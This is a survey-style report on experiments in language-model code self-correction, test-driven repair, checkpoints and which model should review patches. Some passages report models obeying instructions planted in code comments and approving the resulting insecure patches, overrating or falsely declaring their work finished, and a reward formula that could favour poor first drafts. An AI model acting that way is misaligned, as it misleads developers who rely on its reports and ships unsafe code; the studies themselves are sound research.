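A developer can also train a model to revise well. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash without such training. Its accuracy on competition maths problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. It corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and replaced 30% of its correct answers with wrong ones.

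One remedy is to train the model on examples of successful revisions. In one version, the model still changed many correct answers to incorrect ones. In another, researchers added examples in which a correct answer stayed correct, and the model learned never to change its result, scoring 55.0% before and after review. Training on stored examples also taught the model to fix the errors in those examples, which differed from the errors it later made itself.

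SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded responses more likely. The first stage rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. This stops the model from learning to improve only its first attempt and then repeat it. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The rewards are based on an answer key, which the model does not have during testing. On the maths problems, the original model's score fell by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts, while the trained model's score rose by 4.4. On HumanEval, the change between attempts was 9.1 points better for the trained model than for the original.

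Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built on this idea for code in *ReflexiCoder*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 16,800 programming problems. The model writes a program, then a reflection on its faults, then a revised program, and can repeat the last two steps. During training, software tests every version. A revision earns more reward if it passes more tests than the previous version, and less if it passes fewer or leaves a faulty program no better. Keeping a fully correct program correct earns a small bonus. The reward is also higher when the model finishes in few rounds.

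Oddly, the published formula can give a higher score to a run whose first draft fails. Suppose two runs each use one reflection and end with a program that passes every test. The run scores about 2.5 if its first draft already passed, but 3.75 if its first draft failed every test, because the formula rewards improvement. That could encourage poor first drafts, although Jiang and colleagues expected correct ones to score highest. In practice, the trained model's single attempts improved considerably. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

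| Benchmark | Before training | After training, single attempt | After training, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| MBPP | 70.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| CodeForces | 23.7 | 37.3 | 37.7 |

Most of the improvement appeared in the model's single attempt, before any review. Across seven benchmarks, training raised single-attempt scores by 2.4 to 14.5 points, and turning on reflection added 0.2 to 1.9. On HumanEval, reflection added two solved problems out of 164. These gains from reflection aren't a clean measure of revision, because the scores with and without it come from different prompts, not from a draft and its revision in the same run. Learning to revise still seems to have helped the model write better code on its first attempt. On three of the harder benchmarks, it scored an average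 of 5.2 points higher than a version trained only on whether the final program passed.

Reflection also reduced token use. The model used about 2,200 tokens (word fragments) per HumanEval problem with reflection and 3,500 without, because it reasoned more briefly. But it reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 in BigCodeBench, so it seems to reflect routinely rather than only when a program needs it. Jiang and colleagues write that later reflections should ideally improve readability or style, because the first draft should already be correct. In a coding agent, routine reflection of this kind could produce unrequested changes.

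Jiang and colleagues tested mainly on Python and limit their claims to faults within a single file. They did not address project-wide work, such as large refactoring or dependency management. In November 2026, *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* still described existing self-correction methods for code as "single-file-centric".

### Applying the results to coding agents

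An agent that can run code still relies on its own judgement for part of a review. In the `parse_duration` example, running the old function would show that it had always accepted "0h90m", but not whether it should. The agent also has to decide which tests to write and, when one fails, whether the code or the test is wrong. The experiments are relevant to these decisions, and they give good reason to distrust a prompt that tells the model to find faults without giving it new information. They are most relevant when a project has few tests or its requirements are hard to test.

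These experiments can't establish how often a current agent would fix or break code when reviewing its own work. Most require the model to write a complete new answer, whereas an agent can edit two lines and leave the rest alone. An agent can also search the project for other code that calls a function, which might show that a suspected bug is a false alarm. But a project contains much more working code to break than a HumanEval problem does.

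A review pass by a current agent also has a different starting point, because the agent has often run tests and corrected several mistakes before it submits a patch. The review has to find what those checks missed. With the easy faults already gone, the repair rate might be lower than older results suggest. The breakage rate might be lower too, because newer models may be less inclined to abandon a correct answer when told to look for problems. Agents tend to overrate their finished work, so their confidence is a poor guide to which patches need review.

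## Experiments in which the model revises after running tests

A failing test shows that something is wrong, but the model still has to find the cause and fix it. Most experiments on test feedback measure how often the model succeeds, and fewer also measure how often it breaks a program that already worked.

### From error message to fix

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues found that repairing programs had at best a modest advantage over making fresh attempts with the same amount of compute. They suspected that poor explanations of the failures were limiting the repairs. In their experiments, a model first explained why a program had failed its tests and then used the explanation to rewrite it. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-3.5's repairs mostly did no better than its fresh attempts. When GPT-4 explained the failures instead, GPT-3.5's repairs beat both its fresh attempts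 and the repairs based on its own explanations.

In another experiment, 16 programmers explained what was wrong with 40 failing GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 then tried to repair each program many times, sometimes using its own explanation and sometimes a programmer's. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% of the time with the programmers'. On the hardest problems, those rates fell to 3.7% and 14.7%. Although GPT-4 had the error message in its prompt, 32 of its 80 explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 from the programmers. The programmers expressed doubt in seven of their explanations, and GPT-4 in none.

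Newer models make better use of error messages. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to four chances to repair each failing program. All seven improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on MBPP. For four of them, he also checked how often at least one of five fresh attempts at a HumanEval problem would pass. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

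| Model | First attempt | After up to four repairs | Five fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 93.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

Repair did at least as well as fresh attempts for every model except the smallest. It also used fewer tokens, 112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B, but that comparison is skewed towards repair because the two methods stopped at different points. The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, so the model wrote only about 236 programs. Sampling fresh attempts produced five programs for every problem, 820 in total, even when the first one passed. If sampling had also stopped at the first pass, it might well have used fewer tokens than repair.

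The loop ended when a program passed the same tests that decided its score, so revision could not break a correct program. The gains are therefore weak evidence about review passes. Some first attempts also scored too low for reasons unrelated to the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gain on HumanEval, lost points on its first attempts partly because its long reasoning text interfered with the software that extracted its program.

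### Which faults the model repairs

Arimbur found that models repaired some types of error much more often than others. On HumanEval, they eventually repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) likewise reports that models fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, while logical errors persisted. Reasoning models kept improving over several rounds, while the others levelled off early. Logical errors are also the most likely to remain after an agent has tested its own patch.

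*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* follows repair over as many as ten attempts by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models wrote Python and Java for HumanEval, MBPP+ and two levels of APPS. The first revision produced 53% of the total gain in tests passed. By then, the programs that would eventually recover were already 46 points ahead of those that would not. About 38% of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program for all ten attempts. A harness could detect this by comparing each version with the last, then stop requesting revisions.

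Giving the model the full history of its earlier versions and criticisms did not improve the recovery rate, and about 49% of the runs that did not recover repeated one program. On competition-level APPS problems, recovery was 7.5 points lower with the history. A long record of failed attempts may anchor the model to its original approach, though the experiment does not establish the reason.

Whether the model repaired a failing program depended mainly on the task. A failing program was 36 times as likely to be repaired when at least one other first attempt at the same task had passed as when every first attempt had failed. Repair therefore worked mostly on tasks that the model could also have solved by starting again. Olausson and colleagues had noticed the same pattern with older models.

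### Finding a correct program and losing it

An experiment can measure breakage only if the model keeps revising after the program is correct. Gao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, revise 30 faulty Python functions from a HumanEval-based repair benchmark. The model had to revise each function three times, even if an earlier revision had already fixed it. The researchers varied what the model learned about the visible tests, and ran each function five times under each of six conditions. A program counted as correct only if it passed the visible tests and two further sets that the model never saw. The table shows the percentage of correct programs after each revision in four of the conditions.

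| Information before each revision | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error trace from the current program | 82.0 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| Pass or fail only, current program | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Error trace from the previous version | 68.7 | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| No test information | 68.7 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

Current error traces produced by far the best first revision, but that advantage disappeared after the second. The model kept finding new solutions, and the share of runs that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 84.7% and then 85.3%. But 16.0% of the runs had found a correct program and ended with an incorrect one. A benchmark that counts a run as solved if any version passed would show steady progress, even though a developer who kept the last version would be worse off than after one revision.

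The other conditions do not show the same drop, so the experiment doesn't prove that extra rounds are always harmful. It also forced the model to continue, whereas a sensible agent would stop after passing every test. But a developer creates a similar situation by requesting a self-review pass after an agent has finished and the tests pass.

### How an old error trace brings back a bug

Breakage is hard to compare between those conditions because the information given in the first round affects which programs become correct, and therefore which ones can break in the second. Gao and colleagues solved this by giving every condition the same starting programs. For each of 27 tasks, they saved one wrong version and one correct version, then asked the model for a single revision of each, repeating this five times per condition. The model could return the code unchanged. They ran the experiment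 on Qwen2.5-7B and then on Qwen2.5-14B.

In an extra condition, the model received a correct program and the error trace from the wrong version. Another condition used neutral text with as many characters as an error report, to check whether a long prompt alone would cause edits. Each cell below is a count out of 135.

| Information given | 7B: wrong programs repaired | 7B: correct programs broken | 14B: wrong programs repaired | 14B: correct programs broken |
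|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current error trace | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 |
| Current pass or fail | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 |
| No test information | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 |
| Neutral text | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 |
| Outdated error trace | – | 12 | – | 34 |

The 14B model broke 34 correct programs (25%) when given an outdated trace and 4 when given a current one. This difference of 22 percentage points has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 9 to 37, but it was the only one of twelve planned comparisons that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Some of the damage came from having more text in the prompt, since the model also broke 17 programs when given neutral text. The rate of broken programs was 12.6 points higher with outdated traces than with neutral text, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

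One task was to encrypt text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet. The original program shifted letters by 12, so "a" became "m" when the test expected "e". A revision corrected the shift to 4. The researchers then gave the 7B model this correct program with the old error trace, presented as a report on the current code. The trace's input and expected output were accurate, but the wrong output came from the original program. In all five runs, the model concluded that the shift of 4 was the fault and changed it back to 12. It could have caught the mismatch by working out that a shift of 4 turns "a" into "e". The 14B model did not make this mistake, but it broke programs in 12 of the 27 tasks, including some that the 7B model had left intact.

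A coding agent can have the same problem because its conversation still contains the output of earlier test runs. It may also edit a file after the last run and then review the patch using outdated results. The risk is probably smaller than in the experiment because the order of messages usually shows which output is newer, information that Gao and colleagues deliberately hid. They did not measure how often real agents act on outdated results.

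Their remedy is to store each test result with a fingerprint of the exact code that produced it. If the fingerprint doesn't match the current files, the harness must rerun the tests before the model revises anything. When the researchers replayed the recorded runs with this rule, it stopped all 12 breakages from outdated traces for the 7B model and all 34 for the 14B model. The rule should stop these breakages by construction, and the replay doesn't show how the models would have behaved with fresh results.

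The table also reports the repair and breakage rates, which are rarely measured this directly. For the 14B model with current traces, the repair rate was 89% and the breakage rate 3%, which puts the break-even accuracy at about 97%. With neutral text instead of traces, the break-even accuracy was about 87%. These figures are too favourable to apply elsewhere, because the researchers chose only tasks that the 7B model had solved. The 14B model repaired the most wrong programs when it had no test information, which doesn't fit the idea that more feedback is better.

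All five of the 7B model's breakages with current traces came from one task, in which the model replied that it was done and supplied no code. The software recorded these replies as failed patches, although the model had made no bad edits. A harness can prevent this by offering an explicit "keep the program unchanged" action and by never letting a reply without code overwrite a working file.

### When the loop should stop

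The same 900 runs show how much the results depend on the stopping rule. Gao and colleagues replayed them under several rules, each of which accepted the first version that met its condition and rejected the run if none did. The table gives percentages. The model could not see the extra tests, but the harness could run them.

| Rule for accepting a program | Runs accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Accepted and correct, of all runs |
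|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares it finished | 99.8 | 29.5 | 70.3 |
| It declares it finished and the visible tests pass | 79.7 | 2.4 | 77.8 |
| It declares it finished and the extra tests pass | 77.8 | 0.0 | 77.8 |
| A 14B reviewer accepts it | 79.4 | 4.6 | 75.8 |

The model's own judgment of whether a program was finished was nearly worthless, because it declared almost every program finished. Requiring programs to pass tests before being accepted cut the share of wrong programs among those accepted from 29.5% to 2.4%. It also raised the number of correct programs, because a run that failed the tests went on to another revision instead of stopping. Runs averaged 1.55 revisions with this requirement and 1.03 without it.

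These gates probably performed better here than they would in an ordinary project. The visible and hidden tests came from the same benchmark, so a program that passed one set was likely to pass the other. With only 30 tasks, seeing no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 9.5%.

A 14B reviewer without tests was almost as good as the visible tests, which suggests that combining several reviewers could help where tests are scarce. To compare reviewers fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it accepted 70% of the revisions. Of the programs each reviewer accepted, 5.0% were wrong for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.1% for Qwen2.5-14B and 24.0% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model from another company.

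The two Qwen models often accepted the same wrong programs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.64, and they jointly accepted wrong programs 6 percentage points more often than independent reviewers would have. DeepSeek-Coder made many more errors, but they were almost uncorrelated with the larger Qwen model's, at 0.02. The correlation estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.94 for the two Qwen models. The correlations also depend on how strict the reviewers are. When each reviewer accepted 75% of revisions instead of 70%, every pair shared more errors than chance would predict.

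### What checkpoints cost

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the last version that passed the gate. The agent can keep revising, but a new version replaces the saved copy only if it also passes. Gao and colleagues tested these safeguards, which also included matching test results to the current code, in 540 new runs with the 7B model, half with the safeguards and half without.

The unguarded agent broke 13 of the 135 programs that started out correct, and the guarded agent broke none. Of the 135 that started out wrong, the unguarded agent repaired 100 and the guarded agent 93. The guarded agent therefore did slightly better overall, with 228 correct programs against 222. But it more often ended without accepting the program it had, so only 211 of its runs finished with an accepted, correct program, compared with 219 for the unguarded agent.

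Before the trial, the researchers set two conditions for success. The safeguards had to reduce the number of wrong programs accepted, and they had to reduce the rate of correct, accepted programs by no more than 5 percentage points. The trial met neither condition. The unguarded agent accepted only one wrong program in 270 runs, which left almost nothing to improve. The estimated loss of correct programs was 3 points, but the confidence interval extended to 8.5, past the 5-point limit. All 13 breakages that the safeguards prevented came from three tasks, so even that benefit is uncertain.

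The researchers also tested the safeguards on 24 historical bugs from nine Python projects, using four models. Each model had 288 runs with a limit of 15 actions, but few runs got far enough to be informative. The models produced only 5, 12, 6 and 4 accepted patches. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the guarded agent accepted six wrong patches because the tests in the gate did not catch them. In another trial, allowing up to eight revisions instead of one made no measurable difference, but the agents rarely reached the limit. These trials provide almost no evidence about whether checkpoints help a capable agent on a real project.

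The findings on breakage come from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters working on short, well-known functions. They show that a model can lose a correct program or bring back an old bug, but not how often a current commercial agent does so. Part of the case for checkpoints is simply that, if the tests are good, saving the last version that passed takes almost no effort, and the developer can still inspect the rejected versions.

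### Remembering a failed repair

When an attempt fails, an agent can also undo its changes and start again with notes from the failure, as in Reflexion. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues tested this approach in October 2026 on 75 real bugs from Python projects. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini made six attempts at each bug, and 181 of those attempts failed. The researchers then gave the model five retries for each failure, always starting from the original code, while varying the information it received from the failed attempt.

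A retry counted as a fix if it passed the tests that reveal the bug. The researchers also ran the successful retries against each project's full test suite, looking for tests that passed with the human fix but not with the model's.

| Information carried over | Fixed the bug (%) | Fixes that failed other tests | Fixed the bug and failed no other test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8 | 3 of 54 | 28.2 |
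| Transcript of the attempt | 39.2 | 11 of 71 | 33.1 |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2 | 3 of 67 | 35.6 |
| List of failing tests and errors | 35.4 | 9 of 64 | 30.4 |
| Lesson and list | 39.8 | 16 of 72 | 30.9 |

Every form of memory appeared to help, by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points on the bug-revealing tests, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The lesson the model wrote from the transcript needed an extra model call and was no better than the transcript itself. In an early analysis of the first 46 bugs, the transcript appeared to add 18.6 points (p = 0.007), but it made results slightly worse on the remaining 29.

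Running the full test suites changed the ranking. Retries that had received the transcript or the list of failing tests more often produced fixes that failed other tests. Ye and colleagues suggest that seeing how the last patch failed may lead the model to target those tests, but they found this pattern only after looking at the data. Many of the failures were minor. In one project, Black, several came from a test that checks the formatting of the project's own code. Excluding such formatting tests and some timing tests made the gains from transcripts and lessons nearly equal, at 6.1 and 6.7 points.

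Memory seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model from giving up. The model changed no source file in 31% of the plain retries, sometimes because it immediately declared the task done. With a transcript, this fell to 14%. In a new set of runs, the researchers tested whether it would be enough to warn the model that an earlier attempt had failed. The model fixed 31% of the failures with only the warning, 28% with no information and 43% with the transcript. With the larger gpt-5.4, the warning seemed to lower the success rate from 48% to 41%, while the transcript raised it to 58%, but those differences were not significant.

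Memory helped more here than in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, where the full history had no effect or made results worse. This may be because one model restarted from clean code with a record of a single failure, while the others kept revising the same program with a growing record. In both studies, the task mattered more than the method. Of the 181 failures, 63 were not fixed by any of the five kinds of retry, and 17 were fixed by all five.

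Ye and colleagues limited each attempt to eight responses. Some attempts failed because they reached this limit, so memory might matter less with a higher one. They also retried only failed attempts, so their experiment cannot show whether the same information would lead a model to break a correct patch.

### Review against several runs at the same cost

In the main experiment of *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) used current models to test ten techniques for improving code, including self-critique, a separate reviewer and a loop driven by code-analysis tools. Each technique had the same number of model calls as a simple alternative, which was to generate several versions, discard those that fail the visible tests, and keep the one with the fewest warnings from the analysis tools.

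The analysis loop had a similar checkpoint, which kept a revision only if the visible tests still passed and the number of warnings fell. With four calls per task, the loop cut maintainability warnings per thousand lines by more than 60% for every model in the main experiment. But on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests, it produced a smaller share of correct programs than a single attempt did, by 6.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.9 for Gemma 4 31B. The visible tests were only the examples in the prompt, so a revision could pass them and still break behaviour they did not cover.

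Self-critique had a similar effect. It lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on HumanEval+ from 96.4% to 89.5% and Gemma 4 31B's from 96.1% to 85.0%, while gpt-oss-120b, which started at 81.3%, stayed about the same. This pattern would be expected if the first two models started above their break-even accuracy. On programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique made a significant difference to correctness, though the results are too imprecise to rule out losses smaller than about six points. To explain the difference between HumanEval+ and the contests, Kadam suggests that the models may have seen HumanEval+ problems in training, or that scores close to 100% may have had more room to fall than to rise.

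He also ran whole coding agents on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks written in 2026. Each method could use four complete agent runs per task. The first used them for rounds of self-critique and revision, the second for rounds with a separate reviewer, and the third for independent attempts, from which a program picked the best. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by five of the thirteen models, and the averages for all thirteen.

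| Model | One run | Self-critique | Separate reviewer | Best of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.6 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.4 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.5 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18.0 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| **Average of all thirteen** | 55.6 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 56.4 |

On average, self-critique solved slightly fewer tasks than a single run, and it did worse with eight of the thirteen models. The reviewer and the best-of-four method each gained less than one point at about four times the cost. Most of the individual differences are within the margin of error, which is around 4 to 7 points for the models where Kadam reports it. Self-critique's loss of 6.7 points with Claude Opus 5.5 is just outside that margin.

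The small gain from best-of-four also shows how hard it is to choose between finished patches. The selection program relied on the visible tests and code-analysis warnings, and with Claude Opus 5.5 the patches it chose were correct less often than those from a single run. More informative tests would help both this method and the review loop.

In a separate experiment, Kadam compared 66 published techniques for making code more readable, faster or more secure, all on Gemma 4 31B. Only one did significantly better than the simple method of generating several versions and picking one, and 22 did significantly worse. In 66 comparisons, we would expect about two techniques to do significantly better by chance. Of the 29 techniques aimed at security, 23 produced code with fewer security scanner warnings than the simple method, but only 6 produced code that was both secure and working more often.

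## Experiments on who should review: the author, a fresh session or another model

A review pass can fail before any editing starts if the reviewer approves a faulty patch or objects to a sound one. Several experiments test this judgement by having models rate finished code or list its faults. They compare reviews by the session that wrote the code, a fresh session of the same model, and a different model.

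### How well models judge finished patches

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A new instance of the model that wrote each patch then read the task description and the changed project, and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. In this fresh-context review, the reviewer could read files but not run code.

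In another version of the review, the prompt told the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the results of both versions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reviewer scores 1.

| Model | Patches that were correct | Standard review: average estimate | Standard review: AUROC | Bug hunt: average estimate | Bug hunt: AUROC |
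|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.64 |

All three models were far too optimistic. The larger problem is that they gave correct and wrong patches similar estimates, so no threshold would separate the two well. If the models were only too optimistic, a developer could easily compensate by requiring a higher estimate before accepting a patch.

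The models were slightly better at predicting success before any patch existed, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch may make the reviewer more confident. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the model gave a 45% chance of success and warned that it would be hard to know the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. The patch failed, but the reviewer had raised the estimate to 82% after reading it because the logic seemed sound.

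### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

The bug-hunting prompt made the estimates more realistic. Under standard review, 72% of the wrong patches received an estimate of 70% or more, compared with 45% under the bug hunt. One patch added a missing field to a list of data that a library catalogue should fetch. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, correctly found that a later function would still leave the field out of the output, and gave the patch 25%.

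This bug hunt cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23, and GPT-5.2-Codex gained little from it. The model lowered its estimates by about 11 points for correct patches and 12 for wrong ones, so subtracting a constant would have had nearly the same effect. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points for correct patches and 16 for wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. The larger drops for wrong patches suggest that the bug hunt helped these two models recognise them, but neither result was statistically significant.

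The experiment asked only for an estimate and didn't request any edits. If an agent must fix everything the reviewer reports, the same bug-hunting prompt could increase both the repair rate and the breakage rate. In older experiments by Huang and colleagues, a prompt to "find problems" led models to abandon correct answers.

Newer models also judge their own work poorly, though not all of them overestimate it. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to predict their scores on ProgramBench, which uses hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average and predicted high scores even on tasks they had failed. GPT-5.6 Sol was also overconfident, sometimes predicting scores in the mid-90s for runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both recognised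 that the work had gone badly but still predicted about 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

A reviewer that can run code might do better than the reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. According to *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), earlier research found that reviewers that run code and reviewers that only read it have different strengths and work best together.

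### Code that appears as the model's own

A model may also judge the same patch differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate their correctness. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own previous message, or the model wrote and rated it in a single response.

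GPT-5 separated its correct patches from its wrong ones almost perfectly in the baseline, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous message and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for wrong patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own. The bias therefore seems to depend on both whether the model wrote the code and where the code appears. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference.

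Khullar and colleagues also asked models whether they would approve a pull request. They planted comments in the code with fake instructions from a project maintainer to do something insecure, and kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. That figure applies to these security faults, not to ordinary bugs.

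The baseline AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found. The wrong patches were probably much easier to recognise, and models may have seen some of the SWE-bench answers in training. The change between conditions is therefore more informative than the scores. The experiment used short exchanges, so it didn't measure how strong the bias is after a session with hundreds of tool calls. A fresh session avoids this bias, but the reviewers in the SWE-Bench Pro experiment all had fresh sessions and still rated most of the wrong patches highly.

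A model might also prefer its own code to another model's. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested this with pairs of solutions to short Python problems. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description of what the function does, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. After the researchers made the formatting and documentation uniform, Claude's preference for its own code disappeared. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

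A different model may also overrate code that looks careful, as the model that wrote it does. In a small test with 25 patches, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT solved more of the tasks overall, so its higher rating of its own patches may have been partly accurate. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

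### The original session or a fresh one

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the original session with reviews in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Separate sessions then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One error made a function that counted business days include Saturdays.

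The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, and software matched its findings to the planted errors. In the table, the F1 score combines the two preceding columns and is high only if the reviewer finds many errors and raises few false alarms. All values are percentages.

| Reviewer | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1, all work | F1, code only |
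|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 40.7 |
| Original session, first review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 34.1 |
| Original session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 31.9 |

The fresh session's only clear win was over the second review in the original session (p = 0.004). Its 1.5-point lead over a single review in the original session could easily be chance. The second review may also have scored lower because of its prompt, which asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. If the model therefore left out errors it had already reported, its score would drop even if it reviewed just as well.

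The first version of the paper, which used only the first of the three runs, reported that the fresh session beat every alternative. Song later audited the records and found that in one run of first reviews from the original session, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song excluded that run because the descriptions might not have been genuine model output. If it had been included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives. The other runs can't be fully checked either, because their surviving records don't include the model's raw output.

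The fresh sessions also mostly reviewed in English and the original sessions in Korean, while the matching software compared the findings with Korean descriptions. The model may reason better in English, but the software may have undercounted correct findings written in English. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that starting a fresh session improves the first review.

### Adding a reviewer from another company

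In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Working alone, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, which was not significantly different from the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so switching to a different model did not make up for that model being weaker.

To show what a second review adds, the table gives the number of planted errors that at least one of two reviewers found. One GPT-5.4 session failed, so the row for two GPT-5.4 reviews covers 29 pieces instead of 30.

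| Two reviews | Planted errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, first and second review in the original session | 53 of 150 | 35.3% |
| Claude, two fresh sessions | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude in the original session, plus GPT-5.4 | 77 of 150 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4, two sessions | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Claude in a fresh session, plus GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |

A fresh Claude session plus GPT-5.4 found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two fresh Claude sessions (p = 0.006). But GPT-5.4 may have been better at this work, since a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two fresh Claude sessions found together. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found only 4 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, which was not a significant difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the benefit came from using a different model or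 a stronger one.

The two models also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, the mixed pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. D in the formula for shared errors measures this kind of gap. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total to only 87.

The table uses the first run of each condition, which was unusually good for Claude. Across all runs, the mixed pair found 45% to 57% of the errors and the two fresh Claude sessions found 30% to 43%. Song also excluded 14 sessions in which a reviewer from another company crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, so a team would have to allow for some failed reviews. On an older public dataset of errors in model responses, a mixed pair did no better than two reviews by the same model.

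The case for a second model is weaker for code than for documents. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 42.1%, compared with 24.5% for a fresh Claude session. On code, the fresh Claude session did better, with 40.7% to GPT-5.4's 37.2%, largely because more of its findings matched a planted error (47% compared with 36%). Song did not test whether these differences were significant.

False alarms are hard to count in this experiment, because findings about real errors that nobody had planted also counted as false. By an automatic keyword count, about 9% of the false alarms from the other companies' models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of those claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. A reviewer could make the same mistake about a software library released after its training. Severity labels did not help much in sorting good findings from bad, since these reviewers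 marked 55% of their false alarms as major or critical.

### Which model writes and which reviews

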